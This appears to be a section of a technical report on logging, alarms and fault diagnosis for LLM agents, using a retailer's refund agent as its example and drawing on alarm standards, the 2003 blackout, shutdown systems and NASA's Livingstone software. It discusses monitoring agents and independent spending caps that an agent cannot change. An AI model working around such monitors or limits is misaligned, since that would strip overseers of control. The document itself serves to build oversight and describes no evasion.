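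The list is short because the task is narrow. A similar log for the refund agent might record when the agent started, when it sent a payment, when a person took over and when it stopped. The retailer would know that the agent had paid $400, but not that the harness had dropped the customer's email. Similarly, a car's recorder can show that the system was driving when the car hit an obstacle, but an engineer would need other data to find out why the system did not brake.

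A risk assessment can cover failures particular to one agent. The screening agent needs records that reveal bias, and the grid agent needs records of the state of the switches before each command. No regulator could write one useful list for both, and any list for LLM agents might be out of date within a year. But with a risk assessment, the company largely decides what evidence will exist against it. A risk that it overlooks, or prefers not to look for, may leave no record. An auditor therefore has to judge the assessment as well as the log, which takes more skill and leaves more room for disagreement.

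The two approaches work well together, and the AI Act already combines them for biometric identification. Providers of those systems must record a fixed list of items plus whatever else is needed given the system's risks. A similar minimum would make sense for any agent that can take irreversible actions. It could include the record of intent that the harness stores before such an action, the credential used and the model version. These facts are relevant to almost every investigation and do not depend on how the agent works. The risk assessment would then determine what else to log.

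### NIST's work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began consulting on agents in early 2026. In January its Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on how to secure AI agents. In February another NIST centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. The paper also covers logging and raises the problem of linking an action to the particular agent that took it and to the person whose authority the agent used. Neither document requires anyone to keep a log.

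Older NIST guidance covers part of the problem. Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use and private companies may adopt, includes controls for audit records. Each record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of those involved. A record of the wrong refund would meet these requirements if it showed a successful payment by the refund agent at a given time. Operators of LLM agents should therefore also log the data that a diagnosis needs, such as the model's input.

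### What an auditor could ask for

The standards in this table are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. For the AI Act, the table lists evidence that an auditor could reasonably request, since the Act does not prescribe most of these documents.

| Requirement | Who answers for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic recording | Provider | A test in which the auditor triggers an event and finds its entry; a list matching each logged event to a risk or monitoring need |
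| AI Act, Article 19: keeping logs | Provider | The oldest log still held; deletion settings; the written reason for the retention period |
| AI Act, Article 26(6): keeping logs | Deployer | The same for the deployer's logs; the contract clause on who controls which records |
| AI Act, Article 6(3): exemption from the high-risk class | Provider | The documented assessment; the stated purpose; the actions that the agent's credentials permit |
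| ISO/IEC 24970 | Company claiming conformity | The risk assessment and the trigger for each risk; sample entries; a list of who can read or delete logs |
| prEN 18229-1, still a draft | Provider | The events chosen for monitoring; instructions that tell the deployer how to collect and read the logs |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Company claiming a level | The level claimed for each audience, with a demonstration for each |
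| UN Regulation 157 | Vehicle manufacturer | The recorder's output after a test drive with a handover and a simulated failure; results of crash and tampering tests |
| NIST SP 800-53 audit controls | Federal agency or company that adopts them | Sample records showing the event, time, place, source, outcome and identity |

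## Raising alarms an operator can act on: industrial control

An auditor may ask for records months after an event, but an operator has to learn of a failure while there is still time to undo it. In a refinery or a power grid, that means getting the attention of the person at the console. Engineers have worked on this for decades and learned much of what they know from accidents in which the alarm system overwhelmed the staff or stopped working without anyone noticing.

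### What a plant records

A plant's process history stores measurements such as temperatures, pressures and flows, typically at intervals of a second or more. Its alarm and event journal lists alarms and staff commands. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report from an association of oil and gas producers, recommends recording when each alarm occurred, when staff acknowledged it and when conditions returned to normal, and combining these times with the measurements. If staff take longer and longer to acknowledge alarms, they are falling behind.

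A sequence-of-events recorder watches on/off signals, such as the contacts of a circuit breaker, and stamps each change to the millisecond. Suppose a gas compressor stops, and its recorder shows these invented times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:03:22.107 | Oil pressure low |
| 14:03:22.119 | Protective relay orders a stop |
| 14:03:22.171 | Motor breaker opens |
| 14:03:22.930 | Gas flow low |

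The oil pressure fell first, and the relay stopped the compressor 12 milliseconds later to protect it. But if the compressor's shaft drives the oil pump, the oil pressure also falls when the compressor stops for any other reason. A journal that records only whole seconds would list all four events at 14:03:22, and an engineer could not tell whether the low oil pressure caused the stop or resulted from it.

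Even the millisecond order can mislead, because a slow sensor may report the first fault last, and the part that failed may have no sensor. The order is also unreliable if events come from several recorders whose clocks are not synchronised. After a blackout in August 2003, investigators had to piece together the sequence from thousands of data items, and many of the recorders had not been synchronised to a time standard (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *August 14th Blackout*). The task force recommended recorders that take their time from GPS satellites and timestamp each event where they observe it.

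Compression can reverse the order of events in a process history. In a simple scheme, the software stores a reading only if it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount, say 0.5. Suppose a cooling flow of 10.0 starts to fall at 12:00:00 by 0.1 a second, and two seconds later a temperature starts to rise by 0.5 a second. The software stores the temperature change at 12:00:04, when the rise reaches 1.0, and the flow change at 12:00:06, when the fall reaches 0.6. The stored history therefore shows the temperature rising before the flow falls.

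A brief dip of 0.4 would not appear. Some software also stores the last reading before each change, which helps with the timing but does not recover the dip. A plant can instead keep all raw readings for a few days and permanently save those around each alarm. An operator of LLM agents has a similar problem if it stores only per-minute averages of errors and response times.

### An alarm needs a response

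The main alarm standards for the process industries are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) quotes ISA-18.2's definition of an alarm as an audible or visible indication of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". An event that requires no action from staff should be logged in the journal, not raised as an alarm. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering lists informational messages, prompts and reminders among the common causes of excessive alarm rates.

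Under these standards, a company has to justify each alarm in a process called rationalisation. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, describes a team from several disciplines that reviews possible alarms, decides which to keep and documents the reason for each. The retailer's entry for one alarm might state that the agent has refunded more than $2,000 in an hour, that staff should pause the refund queue and check the latest payments, and that they have an hour before the queue pays out. If the payment service times out and the harness then retries successfully, staff have nothing to do, so the retailer should log the timeout without raising an alarm.

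The alarm limit must leave staff enough time to act. If a tank fills by 1% a minute and staff need ten minutes to stop it, the alarm has to sound at 90% or below. A lower limit gives them longer but may be reached in normal operation. The recovery condition applies here too, since detection and repair must both finish before the tank overflows.

Each alarm also gets a priority. The IChemE Safety Centre's target is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. In a university thesis comparing companies' alarm data with the standards, Hills found that the companies assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standards advise. If a quarter or more of all alarms are "high", staff can no longer use the label to decide which one to deal with first.

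The company then has to keep reviewing the alarms, because equipment wears and the plant changes. A common problem is a chattering alarm, which switches on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around the limit. Engineers can fix this with a short delay or with a deadband, for example one that turns the alarm on at 90% and off only at 88%. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests checking proposed changes against the past month's or year's alarms to see how many would have remained. The retailer could do the same with its stored traces before it changes a detector.

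Staff who get too many useless alarms may turn them all off. At the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma in 2018, both the day and night drillers had switched off the entire alarm system before a blowout and fire. IOGP reports that the system would have produced numerous non-critical alarms in the preceding 14 hours, because its designers had not adapted it to different phases of the work. US investigators concluded that most of the alarms would not have concerned the approaching blowout. Shelving is a safer way to silence an alarm, because staff suppress only that alarm for a limited time and the system then restores it automatically.

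### How many alarms a person can handle

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The official investigation report, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 1997, records 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Two people had to deal with them. HSE's shorter account, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and the screens gave no overview of the process that might have exposed the contradiction.

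The best-known limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. ABB, which makes control systems, cites its figures as less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The guide is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), but these figures date from earlier ones. IChemE Safety Centre explains the first by assuming that a person needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading recover. It combines the EEMUA, ISA and IEC figures into a scale, which includes these measures:

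| Measure for one console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. Alarms at Milford Haven arrived at 250 per ten minutes, 25 times the rate at which a flood begins.

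Plants can meet the target for steady operation, but many have not. Reising and Montgomery (2005) studied 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants and found that about a third achieved it. Companies have had two decades to improve since that survey. An average can also hide the periods that matter most. In an example from Emerson, another maker of control systems, alarms averaged 16.5 an hour, just below the level at which the plant would take action, but a timeline of the same data shows long periods of overload.

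### Detecting faults from residuals

A fixed limit on one reading would not have revealed the shut valve at Milford Haven, because "open" is a perfectly normal position for a valve. An engineer can detect such a fault by comparing readings that ought to agree, such as the valve's position and the flow through it. The difference between a measurement and the value that a model predicts for it is called a residual. If y is the measurement and ŷ the prediction, the residual is

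r = y − ŷ.

Suppose a tank contains 1,000 litres. For ten minutes, the flow meters show 50 litres a minute flowing in and 30 flowing out. The model predicts 1,000 + 10 × (50 − 30) = 1,200 litres, but the level gauge shows 1,140, so the residual is −60 litres. In earlier tests on the healthy tank, the residuals averaged zero with a standard deviation of 12 litres. If the engineer sets the threshold at three standard deviations, or 36 litres, the residual of −60 triggers an alarm, whereas a high-level alarm set at 1,800 litres would not have gone off.

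The tank may be losing 6 litres a minute through a leak, or one of the three instruments may be wrong. The engineer cannot tell which from the residual alone and needs another measurement, such as a second level gauge. A leak of 2 litres a minute would produce a residual of about −20 over the same period and would probably go unnoticed.

Lowering the threshold would catch smaller leaks but raise more false alarms. With normally distributed errors, a healthy tank's residual exceeds three standard deviations in about 0.27% of tests. One test a minute would cause about four false alarms a day. A plant with 100 such residuals would have about 389 a day, or 2.7 every ten minutes, which is "poor" on the IChemE Safety Centre's scale even with no faults. To reduce false alarms, engineers often require several successive readings above the threshold, which delays the alarm.

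When nobody has equations for the plant, software can learn from past data how the readings normally vary together. A common method is principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of variables that account for most of the normal variation. For each new set of readings, it provides Hotelling's T², which measures how far the readings have moved along the normal pattern, and Q, which measures how far they depart from it.

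Suppose a pump's flow is normally twice its speed, and the speed usually lies between 40 and 70. At a speed of 60 and a flow of 100, each reading is within its usual range, but the flow should be 120, so Q would be high. At a speed of 90 and a flow of 180, the flow is still twice the speed, but both readings are unusually large, so T² would be high.

The harness could also compute a residual for the wrong refund by subtracting the price of the item the customer complained about, which gives $400 − $40 = $360. Unlike the expected volume of a tank, the expected refund depends on understanding the customer's message, which the agent failed to do.

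#### The Tennessee Eastman test

Researchers often compare detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has 41 measurements, 12 adjustable variables and 20 programmed disturbances. In a widely used comparison, Russell, Chiang and Braatz (2000) set each threshold to allow about 1% false alarms. For fault 4, a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, the Q statistic detected about 96% of the faulty readings and the T² statistic only about 4%. Both missed at least 97% of the faulty readings for faults 3, 9 and 15.

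Those three faults are hard to detect because the control system compensates for them, so the measurements barely change. Neural networks have since raised the average scores, and many papers report detection rates above 90%. But some papers leave out these three faults, so readers have to check which faults each average covers before comparing them.

Good scores on this test may also not carry over to a real plant. Each standard run contains one fault, which starts at a known time, and methods that learn from labelled examples have seen the same kind of fault in training. Real plants also change their raw materials, recalibrate sensors and sometimes have two faults at once. Each standard test run has 960 readings, and the fault is present in the last 800. A detector that catches 90% of faulty readings and wrongly flags 2% of the others would raise about 723 alarms in such a run, and 720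 of them would be correct. Few plants are faulty that often, so a smaller share of the same detector's alarms would usually be correct in practice.

### Ten failures in 10,000 runs

When failures are rare, a much smaller share of the same detector's alarms are real. Suppose the retailer applies it to 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 fail. It catches 9 of the failures, but it also flags 2% of the 9,990 good runs, which adds about 200 false alarms. Staff receive about 209 alarms a day, and only 4.3% of them are real.

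Over a full day, the 209 alarms average about 1.5 every ten minutes, which exceeds the EEMUA figure of one but stays below the IChemE Safety Centre's "poor" level. This average assumes that someone is on duty day and night. If staff have to handle all the alarms in an eight-hour working day, the load rises to 4.4 every ten minutes. At ten minutes per alarm, they would need nearly 35 hours of staff time a day, including 33 hours on runs in which nothing went wrong. The EEMUA figure was written for central control rooms in large plants, and checking one refund may take only two minutes, but 209 checks would still take about seven hours.

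The retailer could reduce alarms to one every ten minutes by lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 1.35%. Even then, about 94% of the alarms would be false. Meeting a target for the alarm rate protects staff from overload but does not make the alarms worth answering. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

Adding a second automatic check is often easier than improving the detector that much. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and one real failure, staff would receive about 18 alarms a day, 8 of them real. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If the harness has removed the customer's email from the text that both checks read, they may well fail on the same refunds.

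Many of these cases don't need an alarm. The retailer has about 30 days to undo a refund, so it can put suspicious ones on a list for the next morning. Alarms are most useful when harm is growing and staff can still stop it, for example when an agent keeps refunding the wrong orders.

### When the alarm system fails silently

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the console staff at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, received their last valid alarm. The alarm software had stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until they overflowed its memory buffers. The rest of the control system was still collecting correct measurements, but nobody was watching them closely. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explains that the staff took the absence of alarms to mean that conditions were still safe.

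At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup took over with the software still stalled, and it failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who did not tell the control room. They finished restarting the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics confirmed that all the expected programs were running, but the alarm program still produced no alarms.

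The staff had other clues. Paper charts driven by the failed servers kept scrolling and drew flat lines at the last valid reading. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called about a power line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's own system showed no such event, and its staff dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees. The IT staff first heard of the alarm problem at 15:42. By 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented a wider blackout, and it may already have been too late for that. The uncontrolled cascade began after another line failed at 16:06. The Register (2004) reported that it eventually left 50 million people without power in eight US states and Canada.

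The failed alarm software and the company's untrimmed trees both contributed to the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American grid reliability council, attributes the causes to decisions by people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. One of those decisions was to run an alarm system that looked the same when it had failed as when there was nothing to report.

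#### Heartbeats

If a system sends messages only when something is wrong, silence can mean either that all is well or that the system has stopped. To distinguish the two, the system also has to send a regular message, called a heartbeat, when all is well. A separate program raises an alarm if a heartbeat doesn't arrive.

The heartbeat has to pass through the function it tests. At FirstEnergy, a heartbeat from the server would have continued after the restart at 15:08, because the server was working. A better design sends a dummy fault through the alarm software every minute and checks that the alarm reaches the screen. If three missed tests had triggered a warning, the staff would have known about the stall within a few minutes, well before the first of the three lines failed at 15:05. They could then have checked the measurements by hand and taken AEP's call more seriously.

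The program that waits for the heartbeat can fail too. Two monitors can watch each other, which avoids adding a third program that would itself need watching. A failure then goes unnoticed only if both monitors fail, so they should not share a server, a power supply or a route for sending warnings. The backup at FirstEnergy offered little protection because it ran the same software in the same stalled state. The screen can also show the time of the last successful test, so that staff can notice a problem themselves.

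The retailer can send a scripted refund for the wrong order through its failure detector every hour, using a dummy payment service. If the detector does not flag the refund, the retailer knows that detection has failed, even though the agent's dashboard shows no alarms. It should mark these runs as tests so that they don't distort its statistics. It could also have the payment gateway hold refunds automatically whenever the test fails, because the agent should not keep making payments when nobody can detect its failures.

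### Keeping the shutdown system separate

A heartbeat still relies on somebody responding in time. IOGP draws the lesson from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that safety should not depend on a person's response to an alarm. Plants with dangerous processes therefore have an automatic shutdown system with its own sensors, computer and valves. It might only close a fuel valve when the pressure exceeds a fixed limit, much as a spacecraft's limit checks trigger a preset response. Engineers can test a system this simple far more thoroughly than the control software.

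The separation matters because a fault in the control software may itself cause the danger. Suppose the controls fail dangerously once every ten years, and an independent shutdown system fails 1% of the times it is needed. Accidents would then occur about once in 1,000 years on average. Now suppose that the two systems share a pressure sensor, and that 10% of the dangerous control failures come from that sensor misreading. The shutdown system is useless in those cases, so accidents would occur about once in 92 years on average, and a better shutdown computer would make almost no difference as long as the sensor is shared.

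Automatic protection also helped spread the August 2003 blackout. The relays that disconnect overloaded lines did not depend on FirstEnergy's alarm software, and they kept working and prevented physical damage to the equipment. But each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Before engineers give a shutdown system control of a piece of equipment, they have to work out how stopping that equipment will affect everything connected to it.

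For the refund agent, the equivalent is a limit in the payment gateway that blocks further refunds once the agent has paid out, say, $5,000 in an hour. The gateway should add up the payments itself and keep the limit where neither the agent nor the harness can change it. A single wrong refund of $400 would still go through, but the limit would stop an agent that repeated the mistake all night. The retailer should set the limit well above its busiest normal hour. If the gateway kept blocking genuine refunds in the week after Christmas, someone would soon switch the limit off, as the drillers at Pryor Trust did with their alarms.

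## How a spacecraft diagnoses its own faults

When a reading crosses a limit, most spacecraft carry out a prepared response and wait for their team on the ground to find the fault. Like a cap on the refunds an agent can issue, this limits the damage but doesn't identify the cause. Since 1999, NASA has also flown software that diagnoses faults on board by comparing the craft's readings with a model of how its parts work.

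### Limit checks, counters and safe mode

NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite (EO-1), which went into orbit in 2000, had a typical protection system. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, describe how one of its monitors checked the battery. If the charge was below 85% in three successive readings, the monitor sent a message to the ground. If the charge fell to between 70% and 30%, the monitor started a stored sequence of commands that switched off less important equipment and put the satellite into safe mode. A craft in safe mode typically points its solar panels at the sun, runs only essential equipment and waits for instructions.

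A persistence counter counts successive readings outside a limit and resets when a reading returns to normal. This filters out brief disturbances, and ESA, the European Space Agency, lists such filtering among the conventional methods of onboard fault detection. Suppose noise pushes one healthy reading in 1,000 past a limit, and the craft takes a reading every 4 seconds. Without a counter, it would raise about 22 false alarms a day. If it waited for three violations in a row, it would raise one about every 127 years, provided the errors were independent. A counter doesn't help with a broken sensor, whose readings can stay wrong indefinitely.

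EO-1 had a second monitor inside its power electronics in case the first one failed to respond. If the battery voltage dropped below 25.2 volts, the second monitor set the recorded charge to 50%, which forced the first monitor to act. An engineer reading the telemetry afterwards would have to know that this 50% was not a measurement.

European missions can build such monitors from standard services. The packet utilisation standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-41C, defines the services a spacecraft provides to its ground team and the messages used to operate them. Through the event reporting service, the spacecraft sends an event's identifier, any supporting data and one of four levels: informative, or an anomaly of low, medium or high severity.

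Under the onboard monitoring service, the team chooses a check for each parameter and sets how many successive results confirm a change of status. A check can test whether a value is within limits, matches an expected value, or has changed too much since the last reading. When the status changes, the craft reports the value, the limit it crossed and the time. A separate event-action service can start a stored command when a particular event occurs.

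With these reports, an engineer can explain exactly why the craft responded as it did. For example, she can tell that the camera switched off because the battery voltage was too low three times in a row and a stored rule links that event to the command to switch off the camera. But she may still not know why the voltage fell.

Engineers can foresee a low battery and test the response before launch, but they can't do this for every combination of faults. If a craft has 50 parts that can each fail in one way, there are 1,225 possible pairs of faults and 19,600 triples. According to *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998), flight software therefore usually relies on simplifications, such as assuming a single fault or ignoring interactions between subsystems. The European standard includes a functional monitor, which raises an event when a chosen number of checks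 fail together, but an engineer still has to think of each combination in advance.

One fault can set off many monitors. Each of EO-1's monitors usually checked a single reading, so a power failure would have filled the display with red warnings, according to Hayden and colleagues. The monitors also could not distinguish a failed part from a failed sensor.

Safe mode protects against many unforeseen faults because it works without identifying the cause. However, it interrupts the mission, and at some moments an interruption would end the mission. A probe that shuts down its engine while entering orbit around Saturn will fly past the planet. The Cassini probe had to enter orbit while it was behind Saturn, where its team could not help.

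### Working out the fault from a model

In 1987, Raymond Reiter and, separately, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams published general methods for diagnosing a system without a list of its possible faults. An engineer describes how each part behaves when it works and how the parts are connected. If a reading contradicts this description, software works out which parts could be responsible.

Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of parts such that the model is consistent with the observations if those parts are abnormal and all the others work. Minimal means that no smaller set within the diagnosis meets this condition. A pair of parts can therefore be a diagnosis even when a third part could explain the readings by itself.

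The standard example is a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. Its inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the third input goes to two of the multipliers, M1 and M3.

| Part | What it receives | Expected output | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 and 2 | 6 | |
| M2 | 2 and 3 | 6 | |
| M3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | |
| A1 | Outputs of M1 and M2 | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | Outputs of M2 and M3 | 12 | 12 |

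The software first looks for conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would output 6 + 6 = 12 instead of 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict.

A second conflict follows from the correct output of A2. If M3 works, it outputs 6. If A2 also works, its output of 12 means it received 12 − 6 = 6 from M2. If M1 and A1 work too, A1 receives 6 and 6 and should output 12. It outputs 10, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict.

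A diagnosis must contain at least one part from every conflict. M1 and A1 appear in both conflicts, so each is a diagnosis by itself. M2 appears only in the first conflict, so it must be paired with a part from the second. The minimal pairs are {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}, since M1 and A1 are each sufficient alone. M2 can't be the only faulty part because it would have to output 4 to explain the 10 from A1, and A2 would then also output 10, which it does not.

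De Kleer and Williams rank the diagnoses by probability. If each part fails independently with probability 0.01, a particular single fault has probability 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. A particular double fault has probability 0.01² × 0.99³, or about 0.000097, which makes it 99 times less likely.

| Diagnosis | Share of probability | Output of M1 | Output of M2 | Output of M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
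| {M1} | 49.5% | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {A1} | 49.5% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | 0.5% | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| {M2, A2} | 0.5% | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The shares compare only these four diagnoses. The shares for the double faults are too high because those faults require a coincidence. For example, {M2, M3} fits only if M3's output is too high by exactly the amount that M2's is too low.

The best next measurement is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty. De Kleer and Williams measure uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Each diagnosis here predicts a definite value at every point, so the expected gain from a measurement equals the entropy of its possible results. The output of M1 would be 4 with probability 49.5% and 6 with probability 50.5%, so measuring it would gain almost exactly 1 bit. Measuring M2 would gain about 0.08 bits and measuring M3 about 0.05, because both almost certainly output 6.

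The engineer should therefore measure the output of M1. A reading of 4 would show that M1 is faulty. A reading of 6 would rule out {M1} and raise the probability of {A1} to 98%.

### Livingstone: from circuit to flight software

*A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes Livingstone, a program that applies this approach to a running machine. In Livingstone's models, a part can have more modes than "normal" and "abnormal". A camera cover on EO-1, for example, could be open, closed, stuck open, stuck closed or stuck partway. The model specifies which conditions hold in each mode and which commands move the part from one mode to another.

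Livingstone receives a copy of each command to the hardware and then the sensor observations, as Dorais, Kurien and Rajan explain in *Remote Agent Demonstration*. If the command is to open the cover, the diagnosis proceeds as follows:

1. Livingstone changes the cover's mode from closed to open, provided that its motor has power.
2. It derives the expected observation, which is that the position sensor reports "fully open".
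3. If the sensor reports "not fully open", Livingstone has a conflict. The motor's power supply, the cover and the sensor cannot all be working.
4. It searches for combinations of modes that fit the commands and the observations, starting with the likeliest.

The search uses the conflicts to skip combinations that could not explain the readings. Each fault mode has a rank that roughly substitutes for its probability, with lower ranks for more likely faults. The rank of a double fault is the sum of the two faults' ranks, much as the probabilities of independent faults multiply. A healthy cover stays shut if the motor has lost power, so Livingstone can list the power supply as the fault without also listing the cover.

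Livingstone can also use the model to plan a repair. According to Muscettola and colleagues, the software takes a condition to restore and searches for the least demanding sequence of commands that would restore it. Suppose fuel can reach an engine through either of two valves, and one is stuck shut. Given the goal "fuel reaches the engine", the software can use the model to work out that opening the other valve is enough, so nobody has to write a separate response for that fault.

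The first version of Livingstone gave only one possible diagnosis, according to NASA Ames' *Livingstone on Earth Observing One (EO-1)* (2004). Livingstone 2 (L2) gives several and revises them as new readings arrive. For EO-1, L2's developers added temporary modes such as "opening", during which the model accepts any reading. L2 checks the reading only after a set delay, so it can diagnose one part while another is still moving, whereas the original version had to wait until the entire craft was steady.

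### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing-1

NASA uploaded L2 to EO-1 in September 2004, together with planning software that could operate the satellite. The L2 model covered two cameras and the data recorder. The team ran 17 scenarios on board, two without a fault and one for each of the model's 15 fault modes. They simulated the faults by altering the telemetry that L2 received.

L2 passed 16 of the 17 scenarios. In the one it failed, the planner switched on the flow of image data and switched it off again before the "on" reading could arrive. The final reading was "off", as expected, so L2 could not detect that the flow had never started.

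L2 could list several candidates and still pass, as long as the list included the simulated fault and every other candidate fit the observations. *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and Christa, reports that in ground tests with the same scenarios, L2 gave a single candidate for 4 of the 15 faults and two candidates for 10. In most of those 10 cases, one candidate was the failure of a part and the other was the failure of its sensor.

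Later evidence sometimes settled which fault had occurred. In one scenario, the sensor that should have reported the cover fully open did not, so either the sensor had failed or the cover was stuck partway. When the planner later closed the cover, a second sensor reported it fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so L2 ruled out the stuck cover and kept the sensor fault as the explanation.

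#### 143 days without a real fault

L2 then ran for a total of at least 143 days, with about 15 imaging sessions a day. None of the parts it modeled failed during that time, so the experiment never tested L2 on a real fault. Hayden and colleagues report two false alarms, both caused by missing or late information about commands.

The first occurred when the satellite began taking an image while still sending earlier ones to the ground. L2 received the recorder's readings but not the commands for the transmission, so the readings looked wrong. The second occurred when the processor was fully loaded. In the log, the camera motor's power comes on 0.31 seconds before the command to switch it on, because the program that passed on commands had fallen behind. The report's conclusion describes the longest run, of 55 days, as free of false alarms, but its results table lists this second false alarm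 at the end of that run.

#### Processor, memory and telemetry

L2 shared a processor with the planner and the recorder's software, and that processor could execute only about 8 million instructions a second. Sensors took readings every 1 to 4 seconds, but L2 had to wait 8 to 40 seconds for them to arrive. In one scenario it listed two candidates where a full search would have found three. The team never measured L2's share of processor time, because their measuring tool did not work on the flight processor and they had no time to measure it on the ground computer. The final report also gives no figure for L2's memory use.

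The ground team could contact EO-1 for about 10 minutes every three hours or so. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* (Hayden, Sweet and colleagues) lists three kinds of L2 data packet: candidate diagnoses with their ranks, changes of mode, and a heartbeat. To save bandwidth, L2 encoded everything as whole numbers, and the ground software translated them back into text. If several modes changed quickly, the ground display showed only the last change. The satellite also stored log files, which the team could download after a test.

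L2 could also list the inferences that led to a diagnosis, but the team left this function out of the flight version. It was part of the debugging code, and using it would have required more bandwidth, a new type of packet and a way to send questions to the satellite. The team on the ground could see that either the cover or its sensor might have failed, but not how L2 had reached that conclusion. To find out, they could run the logged commands and readings through the same model there.

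### Why missions did not adopt it

In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and Moreno (2010) draw on their work flying both versions of Livingstone. They report that no spacecraft project later used it in operations, and they knew of none that had adopted any other model-based diagnosis. They attribute the disappointment to mistaken expectations of its benefits, since several things have to happen before onboard diagnosis saves a mission.

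Suppose a mission has a 30% chance of a serious fault, and the model covers half of such faults. Suppose also that ordinary protection and the ground team would fail to handle 10% of the covered faults, and that the craft has a usable backup for half of those. Onboard diagnosis would then have a 0.75% chance of saving the mission. For a $400 million mission, that is worth $3 million, before subtracting the cost of the software. These figures are invented, and a mission with an unsupervised orbit insertion could justify higher ones.

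#### The cost of the model

Much of that cost comes from building the model. Gathering the necessary knowledge is usually the slowest step, according to Hayden and colleagues, and EO-1 was an easy case because it had been flying for years and its engineers could answer questions. When seven new activities were later added to the planner, the team lacked the resources to model them fully and made only minimal changes.

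The model also left out two systems a spacecraft cannot survive without: power and attitude control, which keeps the satellite pointed the right way. L2 works with categories such as "high" and "low", which suit a switch better than a continuously changing voltage. Hayden acknowledged in Space.com's *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* that the experiment was less challenging than monitoring all of a spacecraft's critical systems.

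L2's developers argued that later missions would be cheaper, since the diagnostic program stays the same and a model of a valve or switch can be reused. They built the EO-1 models and integrated the software within a year. They could also update the model without uploading new program code, a process that took several days or more. But no further missions used the software, so the savings from reuse were never realized.

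#### Faults that the model leaves out

The method can detect a fault that nobody has described, because it compares the readings with normal behaviour. Many parts in L2's model have an "unknown fault" mode for such cases. This mode identifies the part but not what is wrong with it, so it is little help in choosing a repair.

A fault outside the model is harder to handle because the search can only choose among parts in the model. Both false alarms on EO-1 arose from a problem in delivering commands to L2, a step the model did not cover. The 15 simulated faults did not test this weakness because all came from the model.

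Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, probably because a false touchdown signal made it shut down its engine too early. Hayden and colleagues argue that a wider model, one that linked touchdown to altitude, would have exposed the contradiction. They may be right, but engineers had already written a requirement to ignore the touchdown sensor above 40 metres, and that requirement never reached the software specification. The team could just as easily have left the link between touchdown and altitude out of a model.

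#### Acting on a wrong diagnosis

Onboard diagnosis saves the most time if the craft can act on it without approval, but then nobody can catch a mistake first. In the circuit, A1 still has a 2% chance of being healthy after M1 gives a reading of 6, so permanently disconnecting it could waste a healthy part. As with the retailer's agent, the software can act alone when the action is reversible and otherwise wait for approval, unless waiting would be more dangerous than acting.

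The software can also test its diagnosis before it acts on it. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) proposes a program, ActHyDiag, that plans a sequence of actions to distinguish between the remaining candidates. It would deliberately choose an action like closing the cover on EO-1, which distinguished between candidates by chance. The test action must be safe, and it uses power and time that the craft may not have.

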